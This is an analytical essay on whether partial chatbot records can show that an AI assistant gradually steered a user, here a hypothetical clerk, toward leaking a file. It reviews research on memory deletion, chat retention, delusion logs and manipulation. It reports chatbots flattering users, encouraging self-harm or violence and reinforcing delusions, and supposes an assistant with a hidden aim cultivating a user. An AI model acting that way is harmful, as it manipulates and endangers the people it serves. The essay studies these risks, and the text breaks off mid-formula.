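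Ruth's complaint isn't a code, and traces of it could be scattered over months. *MemCut* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested a closer case, using 15 long conversations designed to each cover one to three months of a user's work, family and social life. Together they contained 456 secrets. For every secret, one or more messages stated it outright, and about eight others supported it without stating it, spread over an average of eight sessions. A model that saw only the best of these supporting messages never identified the secret.

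The researchers then deleted the messages that stated each secret, along with anything the memory system had derived from them. They tested five memory designs with multiple-choice questions that the model could decline to answer. In a design that stored every message separately, the share of secrets the assistant could identify through its own search dropped from 91–95% to 57–60%. But when the researchers gave the same model all the surviving material that supported each secret, it identified 85–99% of the secrets across the five designs. Deleting ten more messages, which a language model had picked from 20 candidates, still left 39–76% of the secrets identifiable.

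An investigator would do worse than this. Zhang and colleagues designed the evidence for each secret, used a language model only to word the messages, and checked that the evidence together revealed the secret, so they knew exactly which messages to hand over. The model inferring the secret also had only four answers to choose from. Still, the experiment shows how much someone could work out from the chats Ruth kept. If she asked in March how to avoid her manager at a leaving party, and in April how to word a cold email to him, a reader could infer that she had fallen out with him by then. The reader couldn't infer who first called him unfair, which is what an investigator of steering most needs from the February chat.

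### Deletion inside the model's working memory

Traces of a deleted conversation can also remain in a language model's keys and values, the sets of numbers it computes from each piece of text and uses to write its replies. The numbers for a later message can depend on earlier messages, so they may still reflect an exchange after its own numbers are gone.

Ramesh (2026), in *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?*, added a mechanism to Gemma 3, an openly available Google model, that recorded which keys and values came from which exchange. When a user asked the model to forget an exchange, the mechanism stopped it from using that exchange's keys and values in later replies. Ramesh tested this on 96 conversation histories, three versions of each of 32 cases. For comparison, he ran the model on the same histories with the exchange left out from the start, and separately told the model to forget the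 exchange without using the mechanism.

| What happened to the exchange | Histories in which the model disclosed the answer |
|---|---|
| The model was told to forget it | 54 of 96 |
| Its keys and values were excluded | 15 of 96 |
| The model never read it | 13 of 96 |

The model could sometimes give an answer it had never read because the rest of the conversation, or its general knowledge, supported that answer. The difference between 15 and 13 is small enough to be chance. The instruction to forget worked badly, and in a smaller test it hardly worked at all. In that test, Ramesh asked each of 18 questions 200 times, and a model told to forget revealed the exact phrase at least once for every question. With the keys and values excluded, it produced the phrase for three questions, the same three as when it had never read the exchange.

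In one chat history, a user mentioned how much a bank would lend them and later updated the figure. After Ramesh removed the update, the model answered with the earlier figure, $350,000, instead of $400,000. Deleting part of a memory therefore doesn't always leave a visible gap. If Ruth had told the assistant in January that she liked her manager and in February that she didn't, deleting the February chat might leave a memory that still recorded that she liked him.

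Ramesh also tested whether anyone could tell that a deleted record had once been there. After deletion, he compared the probabilities the model gave to possible answers with those from a model that had never stored the record. The signal was weak: the test scored between 0.53 and 0.73 for each of 16 records, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Someone investigating Ruth would need access to the model's probabilities, a comparison model and a good idea of what she had deleted, so only the provider could realistically run such a test.

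### Finding everything that came from a deleted chat

To remove a conversation fully, a provider has to know which memories came from it. Lin, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents*, reviewed 180 sources and ran some small experiments on this problem. In one, they put a marker into A-MEM, a memory system for AI agents, deleted the original record, and had the system store five new entries that didn't mention the marker. The marker's exact text survived in one of 24 runs. In another, which used only four histories, they could still recover the target in all four after deleting the original record.

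These results are too far apart to support a general rate at which memories survive. In the second experiment, removing everything derived from the original record erased the target, but in those four histories it meant removing all 12 of the initial records. The assistant then failed at every task and had lost the unrelated facts too. If a provider removed records this thoroughly after Ruth deleted one chat, it might also remove what the assistant had learned from chats she meant to keep.

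Cleaning is less thorough when the system has lost records of where its memories came from. Lin and colleagues removed half of the links between memories and their sources. A cleaning process then missed 36.9% of the memories it should have found when the missing links were scattered at random, and 79% when they were missing in continuous stretches, as might happen after a system fault. A provider could therefore believe that it had erased everything about Ruth's manager while most of the derived notes remained.

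The direct evidence Lin and colleagues found on protecting stored memory comes from controlled tests, not from commercial services in everyday use. Someone with access to Ruth's account could read her stored memory if the service displays it. They probably wouldn't find much detail about February, because a memory such as ChatGPT's newer summary changes continually. A note that she distrusts her manager might be undated and might not show whether she or the assistant said so first.

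### Copies outside the provider

The provider's deletion periods don't apply to copies held by users and the people they talk to. The most useful of these copies is an export, a file of the user's conversations that the provider produces on request. If Ruth had requested an export on 1 April, it would include, word for word, the complaint she deleted on 20 April. Comparing that file with her July history would also show which of the earlier chats she had deleted by then.

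A copy saved as a document is less useful, because it lacks the dates that ChatGPT's export includes. In the study by Moore and colleagues, the eight histories that participants supplied only as PDF or Word files account for about 6% of the messages. Screenshots are even harder to work with, and the researchers excluded logs they found difficult to parse, such as image files. A screenshot also shows only what someone chose to capture. The one Ruth sent her sister might have cut off the question that produced the reply.

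Ruth's phone and computer might hold downloaded exports, files she uploaded, or text she copied from the assistant into a notes app. These last until she deletes them or loses the device, and someone would need the device to read them. If she used a work laptop, the housing association might already have the laptop.

Messages to other people can help date a change. If Ruth texted her sister on 12 February that "even the assistant thinks he's unfair", the text would show that she was describing the assistant's opinion that way by then. It would be her version of the conversation, and she might have left out how she had phrased her question. But her sister would still have the text after Ruth deleted her chats with the assistant.

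Payment records don't show what was in a chat, but a bank statement could reveal an account that nobody knew about, unless the account was free. If Ruth started paying a second chatbot company in March, an investigator would know to ask that company to preserve her chats.

The table lists what each trace contains and how long it may last. The periods for Anthropic and Google come from their consumer rules as of July and August 2026.

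| Trace | What it contains | How long it may last | Link to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged chat, Anthropic | Both sides of the conversation | Up to 2 years | Presumably through the account |
| Safety score, Anthropic | A rating, without the words | Up to 7 years | Presumably through the account |
| Feedback, Anthropic | Data associated with the rating | 5 years | Not stated |
| Training copy, Anthropic | De-identified text | Up to 5 years | None intended |
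| Reviewed chat, Google | Text, language, device type, location | Up to 3 years | Only through its content |
| Frequency of use, Google | How often the user opens Gemini | Until the user deletes the Google account | Through the account |
| Stored memory | Facts and summaries, often undated | Until someone removes it or the system rewrites it | Through the account |
| Export | Full text, often with dates and model | As long as the user keeps it | Through the user |
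| Screenshot or message | A fragment or a description | As long as either person keeps it | Through the sender |
| Payment | Dates and amounts | As long as the bank keeps it | Through the payer |

### Logs that users still had

The 19 logs that Moore and colleagues studied came from users and their families, not from chatbot companies. Between September 2025 and January 2026, the researchers ran a volunteer survey and advertised it on a private social media site, through public announcements and by word of mouth. People could describe what had happened and upload their logs. Every question was optional, and only four participants gave details such as age and gender.

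Other logs came through the Human Line Project, a non-profit for people who have suffered emotional harm from AI. The project removed identifying details before passing the logs on. Journalists who had investigated some of the cases also referred participants to the researchers. One participant died by suicide while messaging a chatbot, so someone else must have supplied at least the end of that log.

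The researchers excluded logs in languages other than English, those they couldn't easily parse, and those that seemed to show no delusional thinking. Because all 19 remaining logs contain signs of delusion, the study can't show how common delusions are among chatbot users. The logs also vary greatly in size. One person contributed 121,415 messages, or 31% of the total, and the two largest logs make up 48%.

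The researchers drew up 28 categories, such as a chatbot claiming to have feelings or a user expressing suicidal thoughts, and had a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, decide which applied to each message. By this count, more than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, meaning that they flattered or uncritically supported the user. In 37.5%, the chatbot told users that they or their ideas had great significance, and in 21.2% it implied that it was sentient. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their own messages.

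These percentages may be too high. The researchers checked the model's decisions against the majority view of three human readers. In 280 checks on randomly chosen messages, the model found the category it was looking for 49 times, while the readers found it 25 times. Agreement varied a lot between categories. The researchers recommend the tool only for broad statistics or for picking out messages for people to read.

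Two of the researchers read every message that the model had marked as suicidal or violent, and confirmed 69 of the 81 marked suicidal and 82 of the 133 marked violent. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or referred them to help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in 9.9%.

The paper gives two figures for how often chatbots encouraged or assisted users who had expressed violent thoughts, 17% in the main results and 33.3% in a chart. The introduction also gives the figure as a third. The 17% is probably a slip, because the chart shows 16.7% as the rate at which chatbots discouraged violence.

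In the logs, conversations also continued for more than twice as long on average after either side expressed romantic interest as they did after other messages. Moore and colleagues treat this as a correlation, since people who enjoy talking to a chatbot may both express affection and keep talking. They had no official diagnoses and little information about the participants' mental health beyond the logs and what people told them.

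Despite these limits, the logs include the kind of long histories an investigation of gradual steering would need. Most participants used OpenAI's GPT-4o and supplied months of dated conversations. They had these because ChatGPT keeps saved chats until the user deletes them, and these users had not deleted them all.

### Records that companies passed to the police

Other cases became public because a provider found the conversation first. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office* describes a woman who, by her own account, used Claude as a diary. According to the arrest report, a user wrote on 26 September 2026 that she would "shoot up" the sheriff's office, and mentioned a new gun in a message the next day. Anthropic's systems flagged the conversation, and its reviewers reported it to the police. By 30 September the woman faced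 a felony charge. The allegation has not been proved, and her diary may have contained much more than the two messages in the report.

The same article describes other threats. In August, Anthropic told the police about a user in San Francisco who had threatened its chief executive in a chat. The police did not arrest or charge him. OpenAI reported a Florida man to the FBI over a message he sent ChatGPT in March about killing his former girlfriend. He pleaded guilty in August to charges that included written threats to kill.

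In these cases the company had the conversation and acted on an explicit threat, so the police could get the relevant messages before any deletion period ended. The messages were alarming even without the conversations from the preceding months. Ruth's request for help with a colleague's leaving party would never have reached a reviewer.

The Tumbler Ridge shooting shows how an AI company's judgement determines what outsiders learn. According to Business Today's *Florida woman used Claude as a ‘diary’*, OpenAI didn't alert the police to the attacker's flagged conversations about gun violence because it judged that they didn't meet its threshold for a referral. British Columbia has since sued OpenAI for failing to warn the police.

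The dispute is about what OpenAI should have done with messages that it had and the police did not. A short extract might settle whether the messages contained a credible threat, but it would not show how the attacker's conversations had developed or what their second account added after OpenAI banned the first.

Chatbot conversations also reach courts in cases that didn't begin with a company's alert. According to TechRadar, a Washington Post investigation found at least a dozen court cases that cited chatbot logs as evidence. In *US v. Heppner*, Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that attorney-client privilege did not cover a defendant's conversations with Claude. If Ruth had asked Claude in July whether she had broken the law, the answer might become evidence against her, and it might still exist after the conversations that led up to the act were gone.

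### Cases that nobody hears about

People usually learn about a harmful relationship with a chatbot because somebody still has the conversations. Someone who had deleted theirs couldn't have taken part in the study by Moore and colleagues, however badly the chatbot had affected them. Families who sue and journalists who investigate also have a much stronger case if they can quote the chatbot. Chat records therefore probably survive less often than the known cases suggest.

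Suppose 1,000 people go through something like Ruth's six months, and half of them still have most of their conversations. If 10% of the cases with records become publicly known, but only 1% of those without, there will be 50 known cases with records and five without. About 91% of the known cases would then have records, compared with 50% of all cases. These figures are invented, but any large difference between the two rates of discovery would similarly make records seem more common than they are.

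Cases that reach the police through a provider, by contrast, depend on a message that a classifier can flag as dangerous, so they overrepresent open threats and sudden crises. If an assistant had encouraged Ruth to use temporary chats from January onwards, and she had never written anything alarming, her case would probably not appear in either group.

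## What a partial record can and cannot establish

Suppose an investigator obtains part of Ruth's record. Her assistant kept each conversation for 30 days after it was written, and someone preserved the account on 30 June, so the investigator has her 30 conversations from June. Her sister also handed over the screenshot from April. This evidence may be enough to prove that Ruth asked for help sending a file, but nearly useless for proving that the assistant had changed her.

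How much of the record an investigator needs depends on the claim. The table runs roughly from the easiest claim to the hardest.

| Claim | What an investigator needs |
|---|---|
| Ruth or the assistant wrote a certain message | One authentic copy, with a date and a link to the account |
| A safeguard failed | The exchange, plus the rule and model version in force that day |
| The tone changed | Comparable conversations from at least two periods |
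| The change began at a certain time | An unbroken record from before the change until after it |
| One side led | Both sides' messages, in order, throughout the change |
| The conversations caused the act | Evidence of what Ruth would have done without them |
| The system pursued an aim | Evidence about the model, its instructions or the people controlling it |
| Nothing happened | A nearly full record in which steering would have been visible |

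### Messages and safeguards

An authentic message shows that it was sent, even if the rest of the record is missing. If the June conversations include a question about sending the tenant file without the association noticing, losing everything before June doesn't make it less certain that the question was asked. The provider's copy links the question to Ruth's account, though a colleague could have typed it at her desk. Her sister's screenshot is weaker evidence because anyone can crop or edit an image.

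To show that a safeguard failed, the investigator also needs the rule that applied to that model on that day. One exchange may then be enough. If the provider prohibited help with concealing a data theft and the assistant explained how to do it, the safeguard failed, whatever Ruth and the assistant had discussed in February. Gradual steering is rarely this clear, because an assistant that calls a manager unfair breaks no rule. Some safeguards are supposed to catch patterns across several conversations, and the investigator can't show that one of those failed without the conversations that formed the pattern.

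### A "yes" without its offer

Even an authentic message can be impossible to interpret without the messages around it. Suppose Ruth's first message on 1 June was "Yes, do it the way you suggested last night," and the provider has already deleted the conversation of 31 May. The assistant might have offered to draft a complaint to the association's board, or to find somebody outside who would take a copy of the file.

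Kim and Koch (2026), in *How Much Conversation History Does an AI Agent Need?*, built a controlled version of this problem. They wrote short artificial conversations in which a user settles three details of a trip or reservation while an assistant makes various offers. The user states one of the details outright in half of the conversations and settles it by accepting an earlier offer in the other half. Kim and Koch then cut each conversation down to the user's own messages and the last three messages of any kind. The shortened text still contained all three details in all 64 conversations with a direct statement, but in none of the 64 where the user had accepted an earlier offer.

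Those two counts follow from the way Kim and Koch designed the task, so they illustrate the loss but don't measure how common it is. Kim and Koch did measure how language models handled the shortened text. They told the models to leave a detail blank if the text didn't settle it. Where the offer was missing, Qwen2.5-14B left the detail blank in only 23 of 64 cases and filled in an answer in 40, while one response failed to arrive. When Kim and Koch put the offer back, the model got 42 of 64 answers fully correct, compared with 3 for a text of equal length without the offer.

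The experiment has limits even as a test of models. Adding the same offer to conversations that didn't need it lowered Qwen's correct answers from 50 to 41, so the position and amount of text also mattered. The other model, from Mistral, did badly even with the full history. Still, an investigator who uses a language model to read Ruth's June conversations should expect it to guess what she agreed to. A human reader could make the same mistake, especially if the assistant made a harmless offer later on 1 June that seems to fit her "yes".

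Chatbot users often give important details in earlier messages and don't repeat them in their last one. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (Tannenbaum, 2026) examined 670 conversations from a commercial collection and 7,463 from PRISM, a public one. It used simple word rules to find nine kinds of detail in users' messages, such as a budget, a place, a correction or a request for evidence. In 50.3% of the commercial conversations and 44.8% of those in PRISM, at least one kind of detail appeared earlier but not in the user's last message. Of the conversations in which the rules found any details, only about 26% had a last message that included every kind found.

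The problem was greater in longer conversations. Where users wrote five or more messages, the share with a detail missing from the last message was 72.2% in the commercial collection and 71.0% in PRISM. In 32.2% of the commercial conversations with details, and 24.9% of those in PRISM, no single message contained every kind of detail that appeared in the conversation, so even a screenshot of the most informative message could mislead.

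These figures don't show how often a reader would misunderstand the last message. A user who mentioned a budget at the start may have stopped caring about it, and the word rules can't detect that. The figures also cover only the users' words within one conversation. Ruth's "last night" refers to a different conversation, and Tannenbaum did not count such references.

### Tone, timing and the missing beginning

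The investigator can compare Ruth's conversations from 1 June with those from 30 June, but may find no change. She had been consulting the assistant about most decisions since April, so her reliance on it could be equally heavy throughout June. Her conversations would then look the same as those of someone who had always relied on chatbots that much.

Ruth's January conversations would have provided a baseline of how she thought and behaved before any influence could have built up. Without one, the investigator can describe her in June but can't say how much she had changed. Other sources may fill part of the gap. Emails from January might show that she got on well with her manager, for example, but not how she talked to the assistant.

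Even with both ends of the record, the investigator should compare how Ruth asked for advice on similar matters. Her January messages were mostly about spreadsheets and her June messages were mostly personal, so the later ones would sound more emotional even if she hadn't changed. Sharma and colleagues rated how far users handed over their decisions, from occasionally asking whether to send a message now to leaving the assistant many decisions in different parts of life. If Ruth's March messages had survived, an investigator could apply a scale like theirs to her requests for advice in March and June.

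Experimenters also have to decide when to take a baseline. *Just the Facts* (2026) examines conversations in which an AI argues against a participant's belief in a conspiracy theory. In the standard version, participants rate their belief after explaining the evidence for it. Explaining a belief can make people notice gaps in it, so the starting score, and any change from it, may depend on this order. One group therefore gave the rating before explaining. An investigator cannot choose when to take the baseline and must use the earliest material that survives. If that is the April screenshot, Ruth's baseline dates from at least three months after she opened the account.

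A missing beginning also makes changes harder to date. If Ruth was already calling her manager a bully on 1 June, the investigator can conclude only that she started on or before that day. When a sign appears on the first surviving day of a record, its date may reflect the provider's deletion schedule more than the person's behaviour. To narrow the date, the investigator needs an earlier item without the sign. A friendly email about the manager on 20 January and a hostile screenshot from 10 April would place the change within those 80 days, if the email was sincere.

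### How Microsoft lost track of a stolen key

A theft from Microsoft shows that an investigation can prove a great deal about an intrusion without establishing how it began. The *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the US government created to examine serious security incidents, reports that a hacking group linked to China got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people in May and June 2023. The hackers had a signing key, a secret code that Microsoft's systems used to confirm that someone had logged in, so they could forge proof of login for other people's accounts.

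The investigators could establish which accounts the group had entered and which key it had used. They could also show that safeguards had failed. Microsoft had meant to retire the key in March 2021 but never did, and a flaw let a key intended for consumer accounts open the email of government departments. The investigators could establish all this without knowing how the group had obtained the key.

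The start of the break-in is less certain. The US State Department noticed strange activity on 15 June, and the earliest known access was on 15 May. The Board heard that the hackers might have been inside earlier, because the standard logs went back only 30 days. Help Net Security's *A “cascade” of errors let Chinese hackers into US government inboxes* (2024) states that it is impossible to tell whether they were. Microsoft found that the first malicious activity came days after the group had set up its servers for the attack, which gives some support for a start in mid-May. An investigator of Ruth's case would need similar outside evidence to date her change of mind.

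Microsoft had even more trouble explaining how the hackers got the key. It drew up 46 hypotheses, ranging from an insider who stole the key during its creation to an attacker with a quantum computer. In September 2023 it published its answer in *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition*. Microsoft's account was that a system crashed in April 2021 and an error left the key in the snapshot of its memory. Microsoft then moved the snapshot to a less protected network, and the hackers reached it through an engineer's account. Microsoft acknowledged that it had no logs showing this theft, "due to log retention policies", but called it the most probable mechanism.

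In March 2024 Microsoft added a correction to its published account, saying it had not found any crash snapshot containing the key. It had told the Board in November that the account was inaccurate. Its leading hypothesis was still that operational errors had let the key out of the protected environment and that the hackers had then reached it through the engineer's account. The Board concluded that Microsoft didn't know how or when the group had obtained the key.

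The problem was partly the deleted logs and partly that Microsoft described the key's presence in the snapshot as a finding when it was a theory. The missing logs made that mistake easy, because the story linked two real events, a crash and a compromised account, through a step that no surviving log recorded or contradicted. An investigator could write an equally coherent story about Ruth. The April screenshot shows the assistant taking her side, the June conversations show her trusting it completely, and on the last day of June she sends the file. The step connecting these events would be in the May records, which are gone.

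### Who led

If both sides of a conversation survive in order, an investigator can test whether one side's messages help predict the other's. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, did this with 390,447 messages from 19 people, largely the same logs that Moore and colleagues had collected. A language model labelled whether each message endorsed a delusion, and the researchers then estimated how much each delusional message raised the chance of further ones.

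For the user's next message, the equation is roughly

log-odds of a delusional message = α + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂

Here α is the user's usual level, z₁ is the accumulated influence of the user's earlier delusional messages, and z₂ is the same for the chatbot's. Each z rises when a new delusional message arrives and then shrinks by a fixed proportion each turn. The β values convert that influence into a change in the odds. A matching equation covers the chatbot's next message.

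Mehta and colleagues also fitted a version without the chatbot's influence on the user, as if the chatbot had only echoed what people told it. The full version fit the logs much better. The standard test for comparing the two gave a score of 2,988, while chance alone would give a score above about 16 only once in a thousand tries.

A user's delusional message had a strong immediate effect on the chatbot (β = 5.68), but that effect halved in less than half a turn. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker at first (β = 1.25) but faded more slowly, and after about two turns it was the stronger of the two. The largest average influence was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. For almost half of the chatbot's messages, its earlier messages raised the odds of another delusional one by at least 65%.

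So the question of who led may not have a single answer. Ruth could have brought up her manager every time while the assistant kept the grievance going long after she would have dropped it. An investigator who had only her side of the conversations would miss the assistant's part.

The method needs only a yes-or-no label for each message, in the right order. Mehta and colleagues plan to release their labels without the text. Such a partial record could help to show who led, provided it covered every message. The safety scores that Anthropic keeps wouldn't be enough, because they outlast the text only for flagged chats.

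The analysis has two weaknesses that matter for Ruth's case. First, the labels contain errors. Of the user messages that the language model marked as delusional, a majority of three human readers would have marked only about 67%. Second, once the chatbot's influence on users rose, it stayed detectably higher for only about nine of their messages, fewer than someone might send in one long evening. The analysis can't show whether sympathy in February made a difference in May.

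### From sequence to cause

Causes come before their effects, so an investigator must find the right order of events to show influence. Mehta and colleagues point out that the right order isn't sufficient, because something outside the conversation may explain both what the assistant says and what the user does. Suppose rumours of redundancies spread through Ruth's office in May. She complains to the assistant on Monday, it sympathises on Tuesday, and on Friday she starts copying documents. The rumours may explain both the sympathy and the copying, even though the sympathy came first.

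Having all 180 conversations wouldn't remove this difficulty. They would show what Ruth and the assistant wrote, but whether the assistant caused her to send the file also depends on what she would have done without the assistant. Perhaps she had found real wrongdoing at the association and would have sent the file anyway. To judge that, an investigator needs some kind of comparison.

Other people can provide a comparison. *Just the Facts* includes a group who talk to the AI about something unrelated, such as whether cats are better than dogs, to find out whether belief in the conspiracy theory would have changed anyway. For Ruth, the comparison might be clerks with similar grievances who didn't use an assistant. If they leaked files just as often, the case against the assistant would be weaker. But people choose how much to use a chatbot, so daily users may differ from their colleagues in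 other ways.

An investigator can also replay a conversation from an earlier point, changing one message to see how the same model continues. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, tried this on conversations between nine chatbots and simulated users. A language model played 30 types of user, each with a particular aim and a psychological vulnerability such as depression or mania. Another model scored the chatbots' replies from 1 to 10 for concerning behaviour.

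The researchers took the first reply in a conversation that scored 7 or more and continued the conversation twice, once from the original reply and once from a safer rewrite. The chatbot's later replies scored about 0.4 points lower on average after the rewrite, and the difference had not clearly faded five turns later. In a separate test, they rewrote the user's message just before the troubling reply to make it calmer, which also made the chatbot's reply less concerning. A single message from either the user or the chatbot can therefore affect what follows.

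A language model played the user in these tests, so they don't show how a person would have reacted to the safer reply. The researchers also reached the chatbots through the companies' APIs, without the memory and extra instructions that consumer products may add. Replaying Ruth's conversation of 12 May faithfully would require the original model and the chatbot's stored memory of her from that day, and both may be gone.

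*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) uses messages from real participants instead. The researchers had tried simulating whole conversations, but the results differed from human ones, so they changed one participant message at a time and checked how the AI's next reply changed. The effects appeared in four models from three companies. Replay can give good evidence of how a person's words affect an assistant. It can't give the same evidence of how an assistant's words affect a person, because nobody can go back to February and show Ruth a different reply.

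Researchers can test the effect on people by randomly assigning them to different assistants. Mehta and colleagues rule this out for delusions because deliberately producing them would be unethical. The same objection applies to training people to leak tenants' files, so in both cases researchers have to study smaller changes. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), participants' ratings of their beliefs shifted by nearly 16 points on average right after a conversation with a manipulative AI. The researchers did not measure whether the shifts lasted for hours, days or weeks, and they acknowledge that some participants may only have been going along with the AI for the moment.

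Even a perfect experiment would leave some doubt about Ruth. Suppose 30% of people with a sympathetic assistant copied a confidential file, compared with 10% of people with a neutral one. At least two thirds of those who copied the file with the sympathetic assistant would not have done so with the neutral one. That would be strong evidence about such assistants in general, but Ruth could still be one of those who would have copied the file with either assistant.

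### Whether the system had an aim

In May, the assistant suggested that Ruth keep copies. That suggestion would read the same whether it repeated common advice, came from training that rewarded agreeing with users, followed a secret instruction to obtain the file, or served a goal of the model's own. Mehta and colleagues similarly note that their labels describe what a chatbot wrote, not its internal state.

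If the assistant returned to the manager's unfairness in 40 conversations, there may be a simpler explanation than that it was working towards something. Judging by the logs that Mehta and colleagues studied, a chatbot tends to stay consistent with what it has already written. After calling the manager unfair once, the assistant could keep doing so because the earlier statement, or a stored memory of it, was part of the text it was answering.

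Better evidence would come from outside Ruth's transcript. Hidden instructions mentioning the tenant file would show that whoever wrote them had an aim, which would make this a case of cultivation. An investigator could also run the same model with many invented users. If it also encouraged a contented clerk with a kind manager to copy files, a tendency to please the user would be a poor explanation. If it dropped the subject whenever the user did, a hidden aim would be less likely, although a careful system with such an aim might do the same. The strongest evidence might be finding the outside address in the assistant's replies to other people who had never mentioned it.

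Each of these tests depends on the provider keeping the old model, its instructions or other users' conversations. Even a complete copy of Ruth's account wouldn't include any of them.

### When nothing shows

Suppose the investigator reads all 30 conversations from June and finds no sign of steering. The more likely it is that steering Ruth would have left signs in those conversations, the more reasonable it is for the housing association to conclude that the assistant had nothing to do with the leak.

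Forensic scientists have a standard way to express this, the likelihood ratio. *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons* defines it for examiners who judge whether two cartridge cases came from the same gun. For Ruth, it is the chance of a given finding if someone was steered, divided by the chance of the same finding if they were not. Multiplying the odds before the search by this ratio gives the odds afterwards:

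odds after = odds before × P(finding | steered) / P(finding | not steered)

Nobody has measured how often surviving fragments show signs of gradual steering, so the figures in this example are invented. Of 1,000 people in situations like Ruth's, 100 were steered. The surviving fragment shows signs of steering for 30% of those who were steered and, misleadingly, for 2% of those who were not. That leaves 952 people with clean fragments, meaning ones that show no such signs, of whom 70 were steered and 882 were not. An investigator who finds a clean fragment therefore learns very little, because the chance that the person was steered falls only from 10% to about 7%.

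Suppose the full record shows signs of steering for 80% of the people who were steered, and misleading signs still appear for 2% of those who weren't. Only 20 of the 100 steered people would then look clean, along with the same 882 others. A clean full record would therefore lower the estimated chance that someone was steered to about 2%. Getting it below 1% would require signs to be visible for more than 91% of the people who were steered.

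| What the investigator reads | Estimate if there are no signs | Estimate if there are signs |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment | 7% | 63% |
| Full record | 2% | 82% |

A fragment is therefore much better at raising suspicion than at removing it. The last column depends heavily on the 2% figure, and a longer text has more innocent remarks that could look sinister. If 10% of people who were not steered showed signs in a full record, finding such signs would raise the estimate to only 47%. The estimate for a clean record would hardly change.

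Selective deletion makes a clean fragment even less informative. If people who were steered tended to delete the conversations that showed it, signs might survive in only 5% of their fragments instead of 30%, and a clean fragment would lower the estimated chance that someone was steered from 10% to just 9.7%. Large gaps in a record could also be evidence of steering. If people who were steered were twice as likely to have them, finding such gaps would raise the estimate from 10% to 18% before anyone read the remaining conversations. But people who value their privacy also leave gaps, and the real ratio is unknown.

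*Missing data as data* describes the "rule of three" for judging how much a clean sample can rule out. If an event doesn't occur in n observations, the 95% confidence interval for its rate runs from zero to 3/n. If the investigator had read 30 of Ruth's 180 conversations chosen at random and found no steering, up to 10% of the 180, or about 18, could still contain it, and half a year of gradual steering could fit into that many. June is not a random sample, so the rule can't be applied to the months before it.

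The 80% for a full record may be too high. Sharma and colleagues distinguish conversations that could distort someone's beliefs or choices from those in which this visibly happened, because a transcript rarely shows what a person truly values. They looked for markers such as regret, as when a user couldn't believe they had listened to the chatbot. They found signs that users had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and had acted against their own values in 0.018%. They found no case of a user making a moral judgement that wasn't really their own, but they warn against concluding that this never happened.

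Their results suggest another reason why a reader could miss steering. Among the conversations that could distort beliefs, the most common subject was what other people were thinking or feeling, with chatbots making claims such as "he is clearly a narcissist". If Ruth's manager really was unfair, the assistant's sympathy was accurate, but the chat text can't establish whether he was, because that depends on what happened at the office.

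### Putting many users' fragments together

A provider with a 30-day write clock can't follow Ruth from January to June, but on 30 June it has everyone's conversations from the past month. Some of those people opened their accounts in June, others in March or January. If the provider still knows when each person started, it can group the conversations by length of use and measure, say, how often people in their first month, second month and so on ask the assistant to make a decision for them. This could reveal how behaviour changes on average over six months of use, even though no individual's record covers more than one month.

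The path is reliable only if today's new users will come to resemble today's long-term users, and dropout can break that assumption. In a group of 1,000 new users, for example, 200 might leave their decisions to the assistant from the first day while the other 800 never do. If all 200 are still using it after six months but 600 of the 800 have quit, the share of users who leave decisions to the assistant will have risen from 20% to 50% without anyone changing their behavior. Dropout can also hide harm if people who become badly dependent on an assistant tend to have a crisis and quit.

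Tannenbaum had a small version of this problem, because long conversations differ from short ones in more than length. To show that users add details as they go, he followed the same conversations from message to message. He looked at 187 commercial conversations with at least five user messages. Among those that contained any details, the share in which every kind of detail had already appeared rose from 15.7% after the first message to 71.1% after the fifth. Studying gradual steering this way would require following the same people from month to month, which is impossible when logs are deleted 30 days after they are written.

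Model updates create a different problem, because everyone in their sixth month on 30 June started with January's model and may have formed habits that the current one wouldn't encourage. Weilnhammer and colleagues found that newer models mostly behaved less worryingly than older ones from the same company, with xAI's Grok as the exception. Heavier reliance among long-term users might therefore come from the model they began with. Further snapshots in July and August would help, but people would be using newer models by then. Length of use equals the snapshot date minus the starting date, so the provider can't vary one while holding the other two fixed.

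Pooling conversations fails altogether if they can't be linked to a person, because the provider can't tell whether a conversation from June was somebody's first or their hundredth. One heavy user could also look like dozens of people. The commercial conversations in Tannenbaum's study had no participant identifiers, so he couldn't correct for people who had contributed several conversations. Providers' de-identified copies have the same problem.

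An average can also show a pattern of change that no individual followed. When Weilnhammer and colleagues grouped their 810 simulated conversations by how the risk developed, they found four patterns: almost no risk, a gradual rise, an early jump that lasted, and a rise followed by recovery. If 180 people each changed overnight, one on each day of the six months, their average would climb in a straight line, just as it would if they had all been steered gradually. So even a large, well-labelled pool of fragments couldn't show whether someone like Ruth changed through many small steps or in a single evening in March.

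## Whether more should be kept

An investigator who has only June's conversations can rarely tell whether Ruth's assistant steered her, so the obvious remedy is for providers to keep chats longer. The argument is that gradual steering does harm and shows only across months, and that short retention periods destroy the evidence.

### The argument for longer periods

Gradual steering could plausibly do serious harm, though nobody knows how often it does. The Standard's *California enacts new curbs on social media for children* reports on Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025. His parents allege in a lawsuit that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts over months of discussion. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards became "less reliable" as interactions grew longer. The evidence for an AI system cultivating someone like Ruth still comes mostly from cases of human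 spies and scammers.

The claim that steering shows only across months is right for slow cases, and a little arithmetic shows why. Suppose a provider scores Ruth's reliance on the assistant every day from 0 to 100. Her score climbs steadily from 20 to 40 over the 180 days, but it also varies from day to day with a standard deviation (σ) of 15 points. Someone who fits a straight line to n days of scores will misjudge the total rise by chance, typically by about

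σ × √(12/n)

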